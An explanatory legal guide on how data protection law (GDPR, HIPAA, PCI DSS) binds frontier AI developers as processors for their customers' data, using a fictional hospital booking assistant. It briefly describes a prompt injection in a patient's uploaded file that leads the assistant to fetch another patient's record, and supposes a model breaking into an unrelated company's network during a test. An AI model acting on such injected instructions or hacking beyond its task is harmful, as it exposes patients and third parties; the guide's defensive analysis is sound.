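# How data protection law reaches frontier AI developers through their customers

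## How does a customer's personal data reach the company that built the model?

Data protection law governs how organisations collect, use, store and pass on information about people. The European Union's main data protection law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and covers nearly every kind of organisation. The United States has no general federal equivalent, but its Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers identifiable health data that hospitals, insurers and their suppliers handle. Payment card companies impose a private standard by contract, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS).

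The drafters of these rules had ordinary suppliers in mind, such as hosting companies and billing agencies. The rules can also bind the makers of advanced AI, because few organisations train their own models. Most pay to use a model that runs on another company's computers, and they send it whatever text the job needs. If that text concerns a patient or a shopper, the company running the model is handling personal data for a customer, much as a billing agency does.

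A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The company that trains it is its developer, as OpenAI is for GPT and Anthropic is for Claude. An organisation that uses a model in its own work or product is a deployer. Direct frontier regulation binds a developer because of the model it builds, whoever uses it. Other duties reach a developer because of whose data its customers send it, and these make up the indirect route.

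### One request, there and back

Suppose a small software firm builds an assistant that books hospital appointments, using a model it buys access to from the developer. Two hospitals, one in Germany and one in the United States, put the assistant on their websites. Patients type into a chat window, and the assistant finds a free slot, books it and takes a card payment. In the firm's first version, patients type their card numbers straight into the chat. The firm keeps transcripts on its own servers and would like to use them eventually to improve the assistant. The firm and the hospitals are fictional, but the developer's practices are real.

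A patient of the German hospital asks to move her heart check-up to next week. The firm's server puts her message into a prompt, the full text that goes to the model, along with the firm's standing instructions, the earlier conversation and the record that the server has fetched (name, date of birth, current appointment). The prompt also lists tools, which are actions the model can request, such as booking an appointment.

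Personal data can appear in less obvious parts of a prompt. In the June 2026 version of its documentation page *API and data retention*, Anthropic expects health data in messages, attached files and file names. It tells customers to keep such data out of schemas, the templates that fix the form of a tool request, because it caches schemas separately and without the same protection. They stay in the cache for up to 24 hours after their last use. A firm that listed patients' names as permitted values in a schema would put health data in the less protected cache, even if no message contained a name.

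The firm's server sends the prompt over an encrypted connection to the developer's application programming interface (API), which lets one company's program call another's. The prompt must be decrypted on arrival, and another company may help with that. For example, OpenAI uses a service from the network company Cloudflare to keep decryption of requests to its US and EU regional addresses inside the chosen region. Developers also run classifiers, programs that flag text or images that look like misuse. This checking of customer traffic for misuse or dangerous model behaviour is called safety monitoring.

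The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer fixed during training. Processors convert the prompt into numbers, run them through the weights and produce the output a fragment at a time. Answering does not change the weights, so the patient's name is not stored in them. The name can remain briefly in intermediate results, which developers cache to avoid recomputing a prompt's opening each time. OpenAI may keep these results, encrypted, for up to 24 hours on the machines that computed them.

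The model returns either text or a request to use a tool, such as booking the patient in for Tuesday at 14:30. The firm's server makes the booking and sends the result to the model in a new prompt, which repeats the conversation, including the card number. Booking one appointment can take several of these round trips.

How much data the developer keeps depends on the features and settings the firm has chosen. By default, OpenAI records prompts and responses in abuse-monitoring logs and keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it or where it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. Some features also need to store data to work. OpenAI calls this application state, and it can last far longer than the logs. For example, a stored conversation or an uploaded file remains until the customer deletes it. Anthropic also generally deletes API inputs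 and outputs within 30 days, except for material it needs to enforce its usage policy. If it flagged a session for a violation, its June 2026 terms allowed it to keep the text for up to two years.

A customer can ask for zero data retention, a contract setting under which the developer does not store prompts or outputs after answering. OpenAI and Anthropic grant it only on approval, and both make exceptions. OpenAI still keeps an image for human review if its scan detects possible child sexual abuse material. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and may store the content itself where needed to comply with the law or combat misuse.

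Logs do not become training data by default. OpenAI has not trained its models on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, and Anthropic requires express permission. The software firm could change this by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on the firm's own examples. If the firm uploaded old transcripts for this purpose, the patients' words would help set the weights of the customised version.

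Whether a model's weights can contain personal data is unsettled. *Data Protection and Large Language Models*, a chapter of legal training material on an EU code-sharing site, attributes this to a scientific dispute over how far models memorise their training text. The law on outputs is clearer. A statement about an identifiable person can be personal data even when it is false, so a diagnosis the assistant made up would still count.

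### Four ways to sell or release a model

Developers make models available to the public in four ways. The booking assistant uses one of them, and the patient's data would take a different route under each of the others.

The most familiar route is the consumer app, where a person opens an account with the developer and types. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, users of its Free, Pro and Max plans can delete a chat at any time, and the company then clears it from its storage within 30 days. Anthropic uses chats to improve Claude if the user allows it. A hospital receptionist who pastes a patient's letter into a personal account sends health data to the developer without any contract between the hospital and the developer. In June 2026, neither zero data retention nor Anthropic's arrangement for health data covered these plans.

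Business products bring in about 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*. They include workplace versions of the chat app, which save conversations so that staff can return to them, and the API that the software firm uses. A Chinese account of the company's draft prospectus, 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌* (2026), reports that in 2025 about $3.8 billion came from customers who pay by usage and $789 million from subscriptions. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.163 billion a year earlier. Revenue is only a rough guide to how much personal data passes through these services, but it suggests that deployers, more than individuals at home, now supply most of the traffic.

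A deployer can also buy the model from a cloud company. Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, sells Claude to businesses through its Bedrock service (Fortune, 2026), and Google and Microsoft also resell models. Citing the same prospectus, the journalist 龙 reported in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* that sales through Amazon and Google grew from 11 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 32 per cent in 2024 and 47 per cent in 2025.

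When a cloud company resells a model, the developer may record the revenue while the cloud company processes the data. Anthropic books the full value of its cloud sales as its own revenue, on the ground that it sets the price and delivers the service, whereas OpenAI records only its share of certain partner sales, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). Yet Anthropic's documentation names the cloud company, not Anthropic, as the party that processes data on Bedrock and on Google's Vertex AI. A sale can therefore appear in Anthropic's accounts while Amazon processes the patient's prompt. The software firm can't tell who handles its data from the cloud company's name on the invoice, because a separate product, Claude Platform on AWS, follows Anthropic's own retention policy. The firm would have to check which of the two products it had bought.

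The last way is for the developer to publish the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer. If the software firm did so, the prompts, outputs and logs would all stay on its own servers, and the developer would not know about the hospitals. *Data Protection and Large Language Models* presents this as a real gain in control with a matching burden, since the firm must supply the safeguards that a hosted provider would otherwise build in. It adds that control is of little use to a firm without the expertise to exercise it. The firm could also rent an open-weight model from a hosting company, in which case the prompts would go to the host but still not to the developer.

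### Why the law reaches suppliers

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to process personal data, a processor processes the data on a controller's behalf, and a sub-processor is a processor that another processor engages. In the simplest reading of the example, the German hospital is the controller, the software firm is its processor and the developer is a sub-processor. The hospital and the firm are both deployers, since one uses the model in its work and the other in its product, so a deployer is not necessarily a controller. HIPAA uses different terms for the American hospital's suppliers, and PCI DSS has its own terms for companies that handle card numbers.

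Data laws bind suppliers because a patient would otherwise lose protection when the hospital passed her record on. She chose the hospital and has probably never heard of the software firm, let alone the developer. The hospital often could not protect her record itself, because it has no access to the machines. *Data Protection and Large Language Models* gives the example of a company that uses a commercial model for customer service and struggles to bring data retention into line with the GDPR, because the provider controls the settings. A few firms supply most of the models, so their technical choices affect compliance for everyone who buys from them, which makes these firms especially relevant to enforcement. Customers keep duties too, because a developer does not know what each customer is doing with the model and cannot foresee every privacy risk.

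Laws that regulate frontier AI directly, such as the EU's AI Act, apply because of the model a company provides. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the Act covers providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are established, and adds obligations for models that present systemic risk. Those obligations would apply even if no customer ever sent the developer personal data. Data protection law reaches the developer indirectly, through the personal data its customers send, and would apply even if the software behind the API were a simple spelling checker.

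That difference matters for another, larger claim in *Data Protection and Large Language Models*, that data protection law provides most of the legal response to the risks of these models because many of the harms fall on identifiable people. This is plausible for leaks and false statements about individuals, but much less so for a model that helps someone break into a power company's network, which need not involve anyone's personal data.

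### Safety leverage

Safety leverage is the power to make a developer reduce a hazard of its model that it would not otherwise have reduced. Three questions show whether a rule provides it.

A rule that binds only the hospital may put pressure on the developer by changing what the hospital buys and reducing the developer's sales, but it places no duty on the developer. If the software firm runs downloaded weights, the hospitals' data creates no duty for the developer.

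Whether a duty counts towards safety depends on the hazard. A deadline for deleting logs binds the developer and helps protect against leaks, because a thief is less likely to find the patient's card number in the logs. It doesn't protect against hacking, because it has no effect on how much the model can help the thief break in.

A regulator might enforce an obligation by fining the developer, and a customer might do so by suing or cancelling. A developer's voluntary promise to test for dangerous abilities addresses the hazard directly, but it gives no one leverage if nobody can hold the company to it.

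Even if the answer to all three questions is yes, the last part of the definition must still be met. Both hospitals will insist that the developer encrypt their patients' data, and both could enforce that demand. But a developer that wants banks and governments as customers would probably encrypt the data even if the hospitals didn't ask.

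## What must a developer do when it is a processor under the GDPR?

When the German hospital's prompts reach the developer, the developer has duties under both the GDPR and its contract with the hospital. The GDPR places some duties directly on processors, and a data protection authority, the national regulator that enforces the GDPR, can act on a breach without waiting for a customer to complain. The GDPR also requires the controller and processor to enter into a processing agreement, a contract that must include certain terms and that the customer can enforce.

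Under Article 28 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), a customer such as a hospital may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees that they will protect the data as the GDPR requires. A processor that engages a sub-processor must impose the same data protection obligations on it by contract, so the hospital's duties can reach a company in San Francisco with which it has never dealt.

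Data Protection Hub's *Processor (Article 28 GDPR)*, a German practitioner's guide, lists the duties that bind a processor independently of the controller, including securing the data, reporting breaches and keeping a record of the work done for each controller. Article 30 requires that record to name every controller on whose behalf the processor acts. However, neither Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* nor OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), the two companies' standard processing agreements, requires a software firm to name the organisations it serves. Read literally, Article 30 requires the developer to record the hospital's name, which it has no obvious way of learning.

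### What the processing agreement must contain

Article 28(3) lists eight matters that the contract must cover, beginning with the rule that the processor may handle personal data only on the controller's documented instructions. A payroll bureau might receive a letter asking it to pay the nurses on the 25th, but model developers rarely receive instructions of that kind. Under OpenAI's agreement, the instructions consist of the agreement itself, the order form and whatever the customer sets with the tools in the service, such as a retention period. Anthropic undertakes to use the data only to provide or maintain its services and in line with documented instructions, which also include its own contract. The developer has therefore written much of what counts as the hospital's instructions.

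The rule still restricts other uses of the data. A processor that trained its next model on the patients' messages without an instruction would breach Article 29 and become a controller for that use.

A processor may depart from its instructions where EU or national law requires it to, and it must normally warn the controller first. Both developers have widened this exception to any law that applies to them, including American law, since both are American companies. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national authorities agree on common interpretations, examined similar wording at the request of the Danish authority. Its *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024) concluded that the wider clause does not in itself infringe the GDPR, but that it does not release the processor from the GDPR and nobody can treat it as an instruction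 from the controller. For data processed outside Europe, the EDPB thought such a clause highly unlikely to be enough on its own to comply with the GDPR.

OpenAI promises the warning, but Anthropic's clause on instructions does not mention one. This omission matters less because Anthropic's agreement incorporates the EU's standard contractual clauses (model terms for sending personal data abroad) wherever the law requires them. Those clauses require the recipient to tell the sender when it cannot follow instructions, and they take precedence over the rest of the contract.

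Anyone the developer authorises to handle the data must be under a duty of confidentiality. This matters most when employees read conversations that a classifier has flagged. Both agreements include this requirement.

Security is the processor's largest duty. Article 32 requires measures appropriate to the risk, taking account of the state of the art and the cost, and it mentions encryption, recovery after an incident and regular testing. Anthropic describes its measures in some detail, including AES-256 encryption of stored data, staff passwords of at least 16 characters and yearly attempts by outside specialists to break into its systems. OpenAI refers to measures set out elsewhere in its contract. Anthropic also has the customer agree in advance that its measures are adequate. That would help it in a dispute with the customer, but a data protection authority is not a party to the contract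 and can reach its own view.

Article 32 bears on the model's own behaviour most directly where that behaviour could expose personal data. It does not address whether Claude could break into someone else's network. Suppose a patient attaches a file containing hidden instructions that lead the assistant to fetch another patient's record. The developer can train the model to resist such instructions, and the software firm can prevent the assistant from opening any record except that of the logged-in patient. Article 32 binds both companies but does not divide the work between them. OpenAI's agreement makes customers responsible for their own configuration and design decisions, so under those terms the firm would be responsible for at least the limits on which records the assistant can open.

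The developer must also help the hospital answer patients who ask to see or delete their data. Anthropic and OpenAI both leave the response to the customer. Anthropic forwards the request, and OpenAI may redirect the person who made it. The EDPB cites a 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice that entitles people, with narrow exceptions, to know the actual identity of whoever received their data. A patient who had never heard of the developer could therefore learn its name by asking the hospital.

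The developer must also help its customers with impact assessments. A controller must assess in advance any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people, and Article 35 lists large-scale use of health data as one such case. The controller must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and safeguards. A careful hospital would want to know how often the model confuses two patients or invents an appointment. Both developers promise reasonable assistance, but only for their own processing of the customer's data, and Article 28 limits the duty to the information the processor has. The hospital could not use this clause to make the developer improve the model.

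The agreements differ most on the remaining items and on breach notice, for which Article 33(2) sets the legal minimum.

| Subject | GDPR | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the customer about a data breach | Without undue delay | Without undue delay, and within 48 hours at most | Without undue delay |
| Objecting to a new sub-processor | The controller must have the opportunity | 15 days from notice, after which silence counts as consent; the parties then seek a solution | 30 days from notice; if talks fail, either side may end the affected service, with a refund of prepaid fees |
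| Audit by the customer | Processor must allow and contribute to audits; no set frequency | Once in 12 months, or sooner if there are signs of non-compliance or a regulator requires it | No more than once a year; a summary of audit reports may replace it where the law permits |
| Deletion when the contract ends | Delete or return, as the controller chooses, unless EU or national law requires storage | Within 30 days, unless a law requires storage, a dispute requires it or it is necessary to combat harmful use | On the customer's instruction, with no deadline, unless a law requires storage |

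Some of these terms go beyond the law. Anthropic's 48-hour outer limit applies on top of the legal standard, so the customer gains certainty without losing any legal protection. Anthropic also sets a 30-day deadline for deletion, while Article 28 sets none. OpenAI gives customers a right to leave with a refund, while Article 28 guarantees only the chance to object.

Article 28 lets a processor keep personal data after its services end only if EU or member state law requires it. Both companies also make exceptions for storage required by other countries' laws, and Anthropic adds exceptions for disputes and for combating harmful use. It is uncertain whether an authority would accept these additions. A controller would find it hard to show that data had been deleted or returned "at its choice" if the processor could decide what it needed to keep.

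OpenAI's way of announcing new sub-processors is also questionable. The EDPB expects a processor to flag such changes actively to the controller, but OpenAI may announce them in a blog post and emails only the customers who subscribe.

Audit terms are less contentious than they look. The customer pays for an audit, but the GDPR has no rule on who should. According to Data Protection Hub, a controller may normally rely on certificates and independent auditors' reports, as long as it can still inspect on site when a particular case requires it. Anthropic's exception for signs of non-compliance fits that reading. OpenAI's yearly cap on audits has no such exception, so a customer that used its audit in March and learned of a leak in June would have to argue that the law overrides the contract.

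Anthropic's breach clause covers only failures of its security that destroy, alter or expose customers' personal data. If one of its models broke into an unrelated company's network during a test, Anthropic would not have to notify its customers under this clause unless their data were also affected.

### Who can negotiate

Most customers accept the terms as they stand. OpenAI's agreement applies once a customer clicks to accept or uses the service, and Anthropic's is part of its commercial terms. The EDPB's *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021) state that an imbalance of bargaining power does not justify a controller in accepting terms that break data protection law. The hospital should therefore in principle refuse such terms, but with only a handful of developers at the frontier, it may have few alternatives.

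Large resellers such as Microsoft are better placed to negotiate terms. At first, Microsoft's customers had to accept Anthropic's own terms and processing agreement to use Claude in Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. In January 2026 Anthropic became a sub-processor of Microsoft, and Microsoft's product terms and processing agreement applied instead. A hospital that couldn't negotiate changes to Anthropic's contract could then use Claude in Copilot under Microsoft's.

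Even when Microsoft is the customer, Anthropic insists on retaining data from advanced models such as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Microsoft documentation quoted in Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026). Anthropic stores that data itself, outside the commitments in Microsoft's customer agreement. Microsoft leaves these models switched off by default everywhere.

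### Chains of processors

The Danish authority mainly asked the EDPB how far down a chain of suppliers a controller has to look. The EDPB answered that the controller should have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor available at all times, however low the risk, and that processors should supply this information without being asked. For the German hospital, this would cover the software firm, the developer and the developer's own suppliers, such as the cloud companies whose machines run the model.

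Besides knowing which companies process the data, the controller must check that each one offers sufficient guarantees, and check more thoroughly when the risk is higher, as with health data. It may rely on what its processor tells it, and should ask for more if the answers look incomplete or wrong. It need not collect every contract in the chain, but it should ask for a copy when it has reason for doubt, such as after a breach. According to the EDPB, contract clauses alone are not enough to show that a company has put its guarantees into effect. The controller makes the final decision on each sub-processor.

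For example, BRYTER, a German software company, offers Claude as an option within its product BEAMON AI. Under BRYTER's *Addendum Claude* (2026), whose downloadable version from May still has "draft" in its file name, Anthropic becomes a sub-processor when the customer switches the option on. Microsoft's Foundry service only routes and authenticates the requests. Anthropic processes the text in the United States, on machines belonging to Amazon, Google or both. The legal basis for the transfer is Anthropic's certification under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, a 2023 arrangement under which the European Commission accepts that certified American companies offer adequate protection. If that basis ceases to apply, the standard contractual clauses replace it.

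BRYTER remains liable to its customers for Anthropic's failures, as Article 28(4) requires, and will show them its contract with Anthropic on request. Customers who object to Anthropic can turn Claude off, but they cannot end their main contract with BRYTER for that reason. That seems fair for an optional feature, but it would be less fair if the whole product depended on one developer, as the hospitals' booking assistant does.

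In Copilot, Microsoft is the processor and Anthropic is its subprocessor, but in Foundry, according to an answer on Microsoft Learn, Anthropic is itself the processor of the prompts and outputs. Here too, the customer cannot tell from the reseller's name whose processing agreement protects the patients.

Microsoft has also changed Copilot's default settings. Until late 2026, Claude processed data outside the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to store and process European customers' data within the EU and the neighbouring EFTA countries. Microsoft therefore left Claude off by default for European customers. But a separate setting for its office apps was on by default for European organisations that had joined after 25 March 2026, and it sent their data outside the boundary.

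Microsoft announced on 5 November, in Lamanna's *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* (2026), that the processing would move inside the boundary by the end of the year. The main setting was then still off by default in the EU. Nine days later, Topedia Blog reported that Microsoft would turn Claude on for EU and EFTA customers on 9 December 2026 unless an administrator had disabled it, and erik365.blog's *Microsoft Claude Models Move to EU Data Boundary in 2026* (2026) gives the same date. Administrators can still turn it off afterwards.

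Such a default is probably compatible with Article 28, which lets a controller give general permission for sub-processors as long as the processor tells it of changes and gives it a chance to object. But a hospital whose administrator overlooks the notice will have approved Anthropic as a sub-processor by doing nothing.

Pressure from customers with data protection duties very likely helped bring Claude into the boundary. Microsoft describes the boundary as going beyond what regulation requires, and before the move European buyers had to choose between Claude and local processing. The move changed where the model runs but not its abilities.

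### When a court orders the data kept

A court order can override a developer's promise to delete data, as OpenAI's customers found in 2025. The New York Times and other publishers had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and argued that deleted conversations might contain evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in Manhattan, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The judge in charge of the case, Sidney Stein, rejected OpenAI's objection in June.

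The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, but not Enterprise or Edu. It also covered API customers, except those with a zero data retention agreement. On 9 October 2025 Wang approved the parties' agreement to end the general preservation duty as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already preserved, and to continue preserving logs from accounts that the publishers had flagged.

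If the booking assistant had been running on OpenAI's API with default settings that summer, OpenAI would have had to keep the German patient's conversation beyond the usual 30 days because of a newspaper's lawsuit in the United States. The hospital could not have instructed OpenAI to delete it. The GDPR's exception for legal duties refers to EU and member state law, so it does not cover an American order. The EDPB's opinion, adopted seven months earlier, distinguishes foreign laws that respect the essence of European rights and go no further than is necessary and proportionate from those that do not. A hospital could hardly have made that judgement about a live lawsuit in the time available.

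OpenAI's current agreement took effect in January 2026, after the order had ended. Under it, if a law requires OpenAI to keep data after a contract ends, OpenAI will isolate the data and use it only as that law requires. This limits how OpenAI can use the data, but not how long it keeps it. Among API customers, the order did not affect only those for whom OpenAI had stored nothing.

### Liability and fines

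Under Article 82, anyone who suffers damage from an infringement of the GDPR can claim compensation from the controller or the processor. A processor is liable only if it has broken a duty that the GDPR places specifically on processors, or has acted outside or against the controller's lawful instructions. Even then, it is not liable if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the harm. Where several companies are liable for the same damage, each owes the victim the full amount, and a company that pays it can recover the others' shares.

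So if the developer left its logs unprotected and a thief published the patient's messages, she could sue the developer directly, although she has no contract with it. The limits on liability in its commercial terms would not bind her. If the assistant gave her the wrong date and she missed her check-up, a claim against the developer under Article 82 would be much harder, because the developer might have followed the controller's instructions and kept the data secure.

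Among the companies, the software firm carries most of the risk, because Article 28(4) makes it fully liable to the hospital for the developer's data protection failures. The firm can try to recover the money from the developer, but the limits in their contract do apply to that claim, so a small firm could owe a hospital far more than it could recover.

Article 83 sets two ceilings for fines. The lower is €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and applies to breaches of Articles 25 to 39. Those articles include all the processor's duties on contracts, records, security and breach notice. The higher ceiling is €20 million or 4 per cent, and applies to breaches of the basic principles of lawful processing, of people's rights and of the rules on sending data abroad, and to disobeying an authority's order. A developer acting as a processor would normally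 face the lower ceiling. It could face the higher one if it sent data abroad unlawfully, disobeyed an order or became a controller.

Even under the lower ceiling, the maximum fine for Anthropic based on its 2026 turnover could exceed $326 million, given its half-year revenue of $16.3 billion. Actual fines may differ from this maximum.

### The German hospital's contract

Suppose the software firm has accepted a developer's standard terms online and now asks the hospital to approve the arrangement. The hospital's lawyer would find that the contract's schedules don't properly cover health data. Article 28 requires the contract to state what type of personal data the processor will handle, and health data is one of the GDPR's special categories. Anthropic's schedule lists "None" under that heading, and OpenAI's provides for sensitive data only if a user includes it unexpectedly. A request to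 move a heart check-up is health data, and such requests are to be expected in a hospital's booking assistant. The firm would need the developer to agree to a different description.

Anthropic's agreement treats the customer as the controller, but the firm is itself a processor. Anthropic also incorporates the version of the standard contractual clauses written for two processors, so the contract can accommodate the firm's role. The right to audit belongs to the firm, not the hospital, and both developers attach confidentiality conditions, so the hospital would have to make sure that the firm may share the results with it.

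Passing notices along the chain takes time. If Anthropic announces a new sub-processor and the firm takes a week to forward the notice, the hospital has eight days left to object. After a breach, Anthropic has up to 48 hours to tell the firm, which must tell the hospital without undue delay. The GDPR as adopted in 2016 then gives the hospital up to 72 hours to notify its data protection authority. Even if the firm told the hospital immediately, the authority might not hear of the breach until five days after Anthropic discovered it. The hospital can require the firm to act faster by contract, but it has no contract with Anthropic.

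The hardest problem lies outside the GDPR, in section 203 of the German Criminal Code, which makes it an offence for doctors, lawyers and certain other professionals to reveal secrets entrusted to them. They may share secrets with outside helpers whose services they need, but must ensure that those helpers are bound to secrecy. BRYTER warns its customers that Anthropic has given it no specific undertaking on this point. It tells them to check their own professional duties before using Claude for such secrets, and requires them to indemnify BRYTER if they get it wrong. BRYTER does not say whether it asked for an undertaking and was refused. A hospital in the same position would need such an undertaking before any patient used the assistant.

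If the developer declined, the hospital could look for another developer or ask the firm to run an open-weight model. The firm could also replace each patient's name and date of birth with a code before the prompt left its server, a technique that Article 32 recommends where appropriate. That would work for the record the server fetches, but less well for the chat window, where patients can type whatever they like.

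## When is the developer responsible for the data in its own right?

The developer is a controller for the data it used to train the model, because it decided to build the model and chose the text for it. Much of that text concerns people who have never dealt with the company. As controller, the developer needs its own legal basis, must normally inform the people concerned, and must deal with their objections and requests for deletion. When it answers the German hospital's prompts, it is a processor, because it is working on the hospital's behalf. A company can hold both roles for different uses of data, so lawyers have to assess each use separately.

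### How to tell a controller from a processor

Under the EDPB's Guidelines 07/2020, who decides why and how to process the data is normally a question of fact. The wording of a contract can help answer it but is not always decisive, and a company can be a controller without having access to the data.

A controller may leave some practical decisions to its processor. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2020), writing about the draft EDPB guidelines, only a controller may decide the essential means: which data to process, whose data, for how long, and who has access. A processor may choose the hardware, software and security measures, so a developer remains a processor when it picks its own chips and encryption. Retention is harder to classify, because it is one of the essential means but the developer usually sets the default. The developer could argue that the customer adopted the 30-day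 period by accepting the contract, but that argument is weaker if the customer cannot shorten the period.

The French data protection authority, the CNIL, defines essential means more broadly. Its guidance includes hardware, software and security, and by that test alone almost every hosted model provider would look like a controller. The broader definition should seldom change the result, because the CNIL also considers who decided the purpose of the processing.

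Under Article 28(10), a processor that breaks the GDPR by deciding the purposes and means of processing itself is treated as the controller for that processing. Bird & Bird point out in *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on controllers and processors* that a contract calling the company a processor does not prevent this. Becoming a controller does not make the use lawful. The company takes on a controller's duties for data it had no right to use, and will probably have no legal basis for using it.

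If the software firm used its transcripts to improve the booking assistant for all its clients without the German hospital's instruction, it would become a controller of the patients' health data.

### Training, consumer chat and fine-tuning

A developer is most clearly responsible in its own right when it trains on public data. The CNIL treats a company that trains a language model on text from the open internet as a controller, because it decides the purpose (offering a chatbot) and selects the data. The company is still the controller if it hires a contractor to assemble the dataset to its detailed instructions. Whoever published the text is responsible for publishing it, but in principle not for what the developer does with it.

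Developers can hardly ask everyone named on the internet for consent, so they often rely on legitimate interest, a legal basis in Article 6(1)(f). The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) applies the three-step test for this basis to AI models. First, the interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, and building a chatbot can qualify. Second, the processing must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would do. Third, the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the developer's interest. This depends partly on whether those people could reasonably have expected this use of their data. A developer can improve its position by, for example, skipping sites that object to scraping or leaving time between collection and training for people to exercise their rights.

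Processing health data and the other special categories requires a further exception, and a large scrape of the internet is bound to include some of this data. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that when a company collects a dataset as a block and can't separate out the sensitive items, a single such item makes processing the whole set prohibited unless an exception applies. Read strictly, that judgment makes mass scraping very hard to justify.

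Training a general model on customers' prompts would also serve the developer's own purpose, so the default no-training terms for API data help keep OpenAI and Anthropic processors. Even if the hospital agreed to training, improving GPT or Claude would hardly be the hospital's own purpose. The hospital would more naturally be seen as disclosing patients' data to a second controller, and each would need a legal basis and an exception for health data. A no-training term also does not rule out other uses. *Data Protection and Large Language Models* warns that many providers keep data for diagnostics or to improve performance, and advises customers to check their contracts for this. Whether safety monitoring is also a purpose of the developer's own came into dispute in 2026.

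Consumer chat usually has no business customer to act as controller. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2024), which the company has since replaced, named Anthropic as controller when someone used Claude for personal purposes, and as processor when an employer provided the account. It ruled out training on a consumer's chats unless the user opted in, the user reported a conversation to Anthropic, or Anthropic flagged a conversation for safety review. Anthropic might use the text of flagged conversations to train models that detect misuse.

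An EDPB taskforce on ChatGPT concluded in May 2024 that a developer can't pass responsibility to its users by forbidding them to enter other people's data, because anyone who offers a chatbot to the public must expect people to type personal data into it. Moerel and Storm agree in *Data subjects as controllers*, arguing that the individual has no real influence over the chatbot beyond choosing to use it. So if a hospital receptionist pastes a patient's letter into a personal account, the developer can't rely on a clause prohibiting this.

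A developer that fine-tunes a model can be a controller or a processor. The CNIL treats a provider as a controller if it retrains a model on data it assembled on its own initiative and for its own purpose. If the German hospital instead asked for a model fine-tuned on its old transcripts, for use only in its own assistant, the hospital would set the purpose and the firm and the developer would remain processors. The hospital would still need a legal basis for the new use, because the patients wrote those messages to book appointments. If the customised weights contain patients' data, deleting the transcripts when the contract ends would not be enough to satisfy Article 28.

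### Do the weights hold personal data?

The Danish authority said in October 2023 that a model is not itself personal data, only the result of processing personal data. Hamburg's data protection commissioner went further and argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that large language models do not store personal data. Moerel and Storm report that, on this view, nobody can direct a request for access or deletion at the model itself, and illegal training does not make later use of the model unlawful. The deployer is responsible for prompts and outputs.

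That September, the Irish authority asked the EDPB for an opinion, noting that the national authorities had no common position. The EDPB answered in December with Opinion 28/2024. It accepted part of the Hamburg argument, that a model usually contains no records that anyone could isolate, only parameters that represent statistical relationships. But information can relate to a person even in a form that only a machine can read. The EDPB's test is therefore whether anyone could extract the information by means they are reasonably likely to use.

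Experiments on extracting training data are the main evidence that this can happen, and the EDPB cites several. In one, Carlini and colleagues (2021) recovered hundreds of passages word for word from OpenAI's GPT-2, some with names, telephone numbers and email addresses. In another, Nasr and colleagues (2023) recovered thousands of training passages from ChatGPT through ordinary paid queries. Both used models that are now old, and developers may have made newer ones more resistant. The experiments still show that the blanket claim is false, because at least some models could reproduce the personal data of identifiable people.

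Under the EDPB's test, a model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that personal data about people in its training data could be extracted directly from it, or obtained through queries, even by accident. The likelihood of each must be insignificant for every person in the training data, so a model that could reproduce only one person's telephone number would fail. A model built to supply personal data, such as one fine-tuned to mimic someone's voice, is never anonymous.

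A data protection authority would examine how the developer chose and filtered its sources and whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. It would also look at tests against known attacks, although passing them is evidence only that the model resists those attacks. Output filters can make it harder to obtain personal data through queries, but someone who has the weights can bypass them. A developer that publishes its weights will therefore find it harder to show that its model is anonymous than one that keeps a model for its own staff.

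The developer has to document all this, and if the authority can't confirm the claim, it may find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. It matters that the developer bears this burden, because individuals are badly placed to prove anything themselves. Membership inference tries to detect statistically whether a particular record was in the training data, but a 2024 paper by Zhang and colleagues, also on the EDPB's list, argues that such attacks cannot prove that it was.

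Moerel and Storm object to the consequences of the Hamburg view. Someone using a chatbot at home is usually exempt from the GDPR, so if the user counts as the deployer and the provider is not responsible either, nobody is accountable to a third person whose data the user typed in. This is a good reason to treat the provider of a consumer chatbot as a controller, as the taskforce in effect did. It has little bearing on what the weights contain, because a provider can be responsible for prompts and outputs whichever view is right.

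The two views lead to different results in other cases.

| Situation | If the weights hold no personal data | If they do |
|---|---|---|
| Someone asks the developer to delete their data from the model | The right covers training files and logs, but not the model | The developer has to deal with the request, subject to the usual conditions for deletion |
| The developer trained the model unlawfully | An authority can act against the developer, but later use of the model is unaffected | Later use may be unlawful too |
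| A company downloads the weights | The GDPR covers only what the company puts in and gets out | Storing the model is itself processing, so the company needs a legal basis for it |

### When the training broke the law

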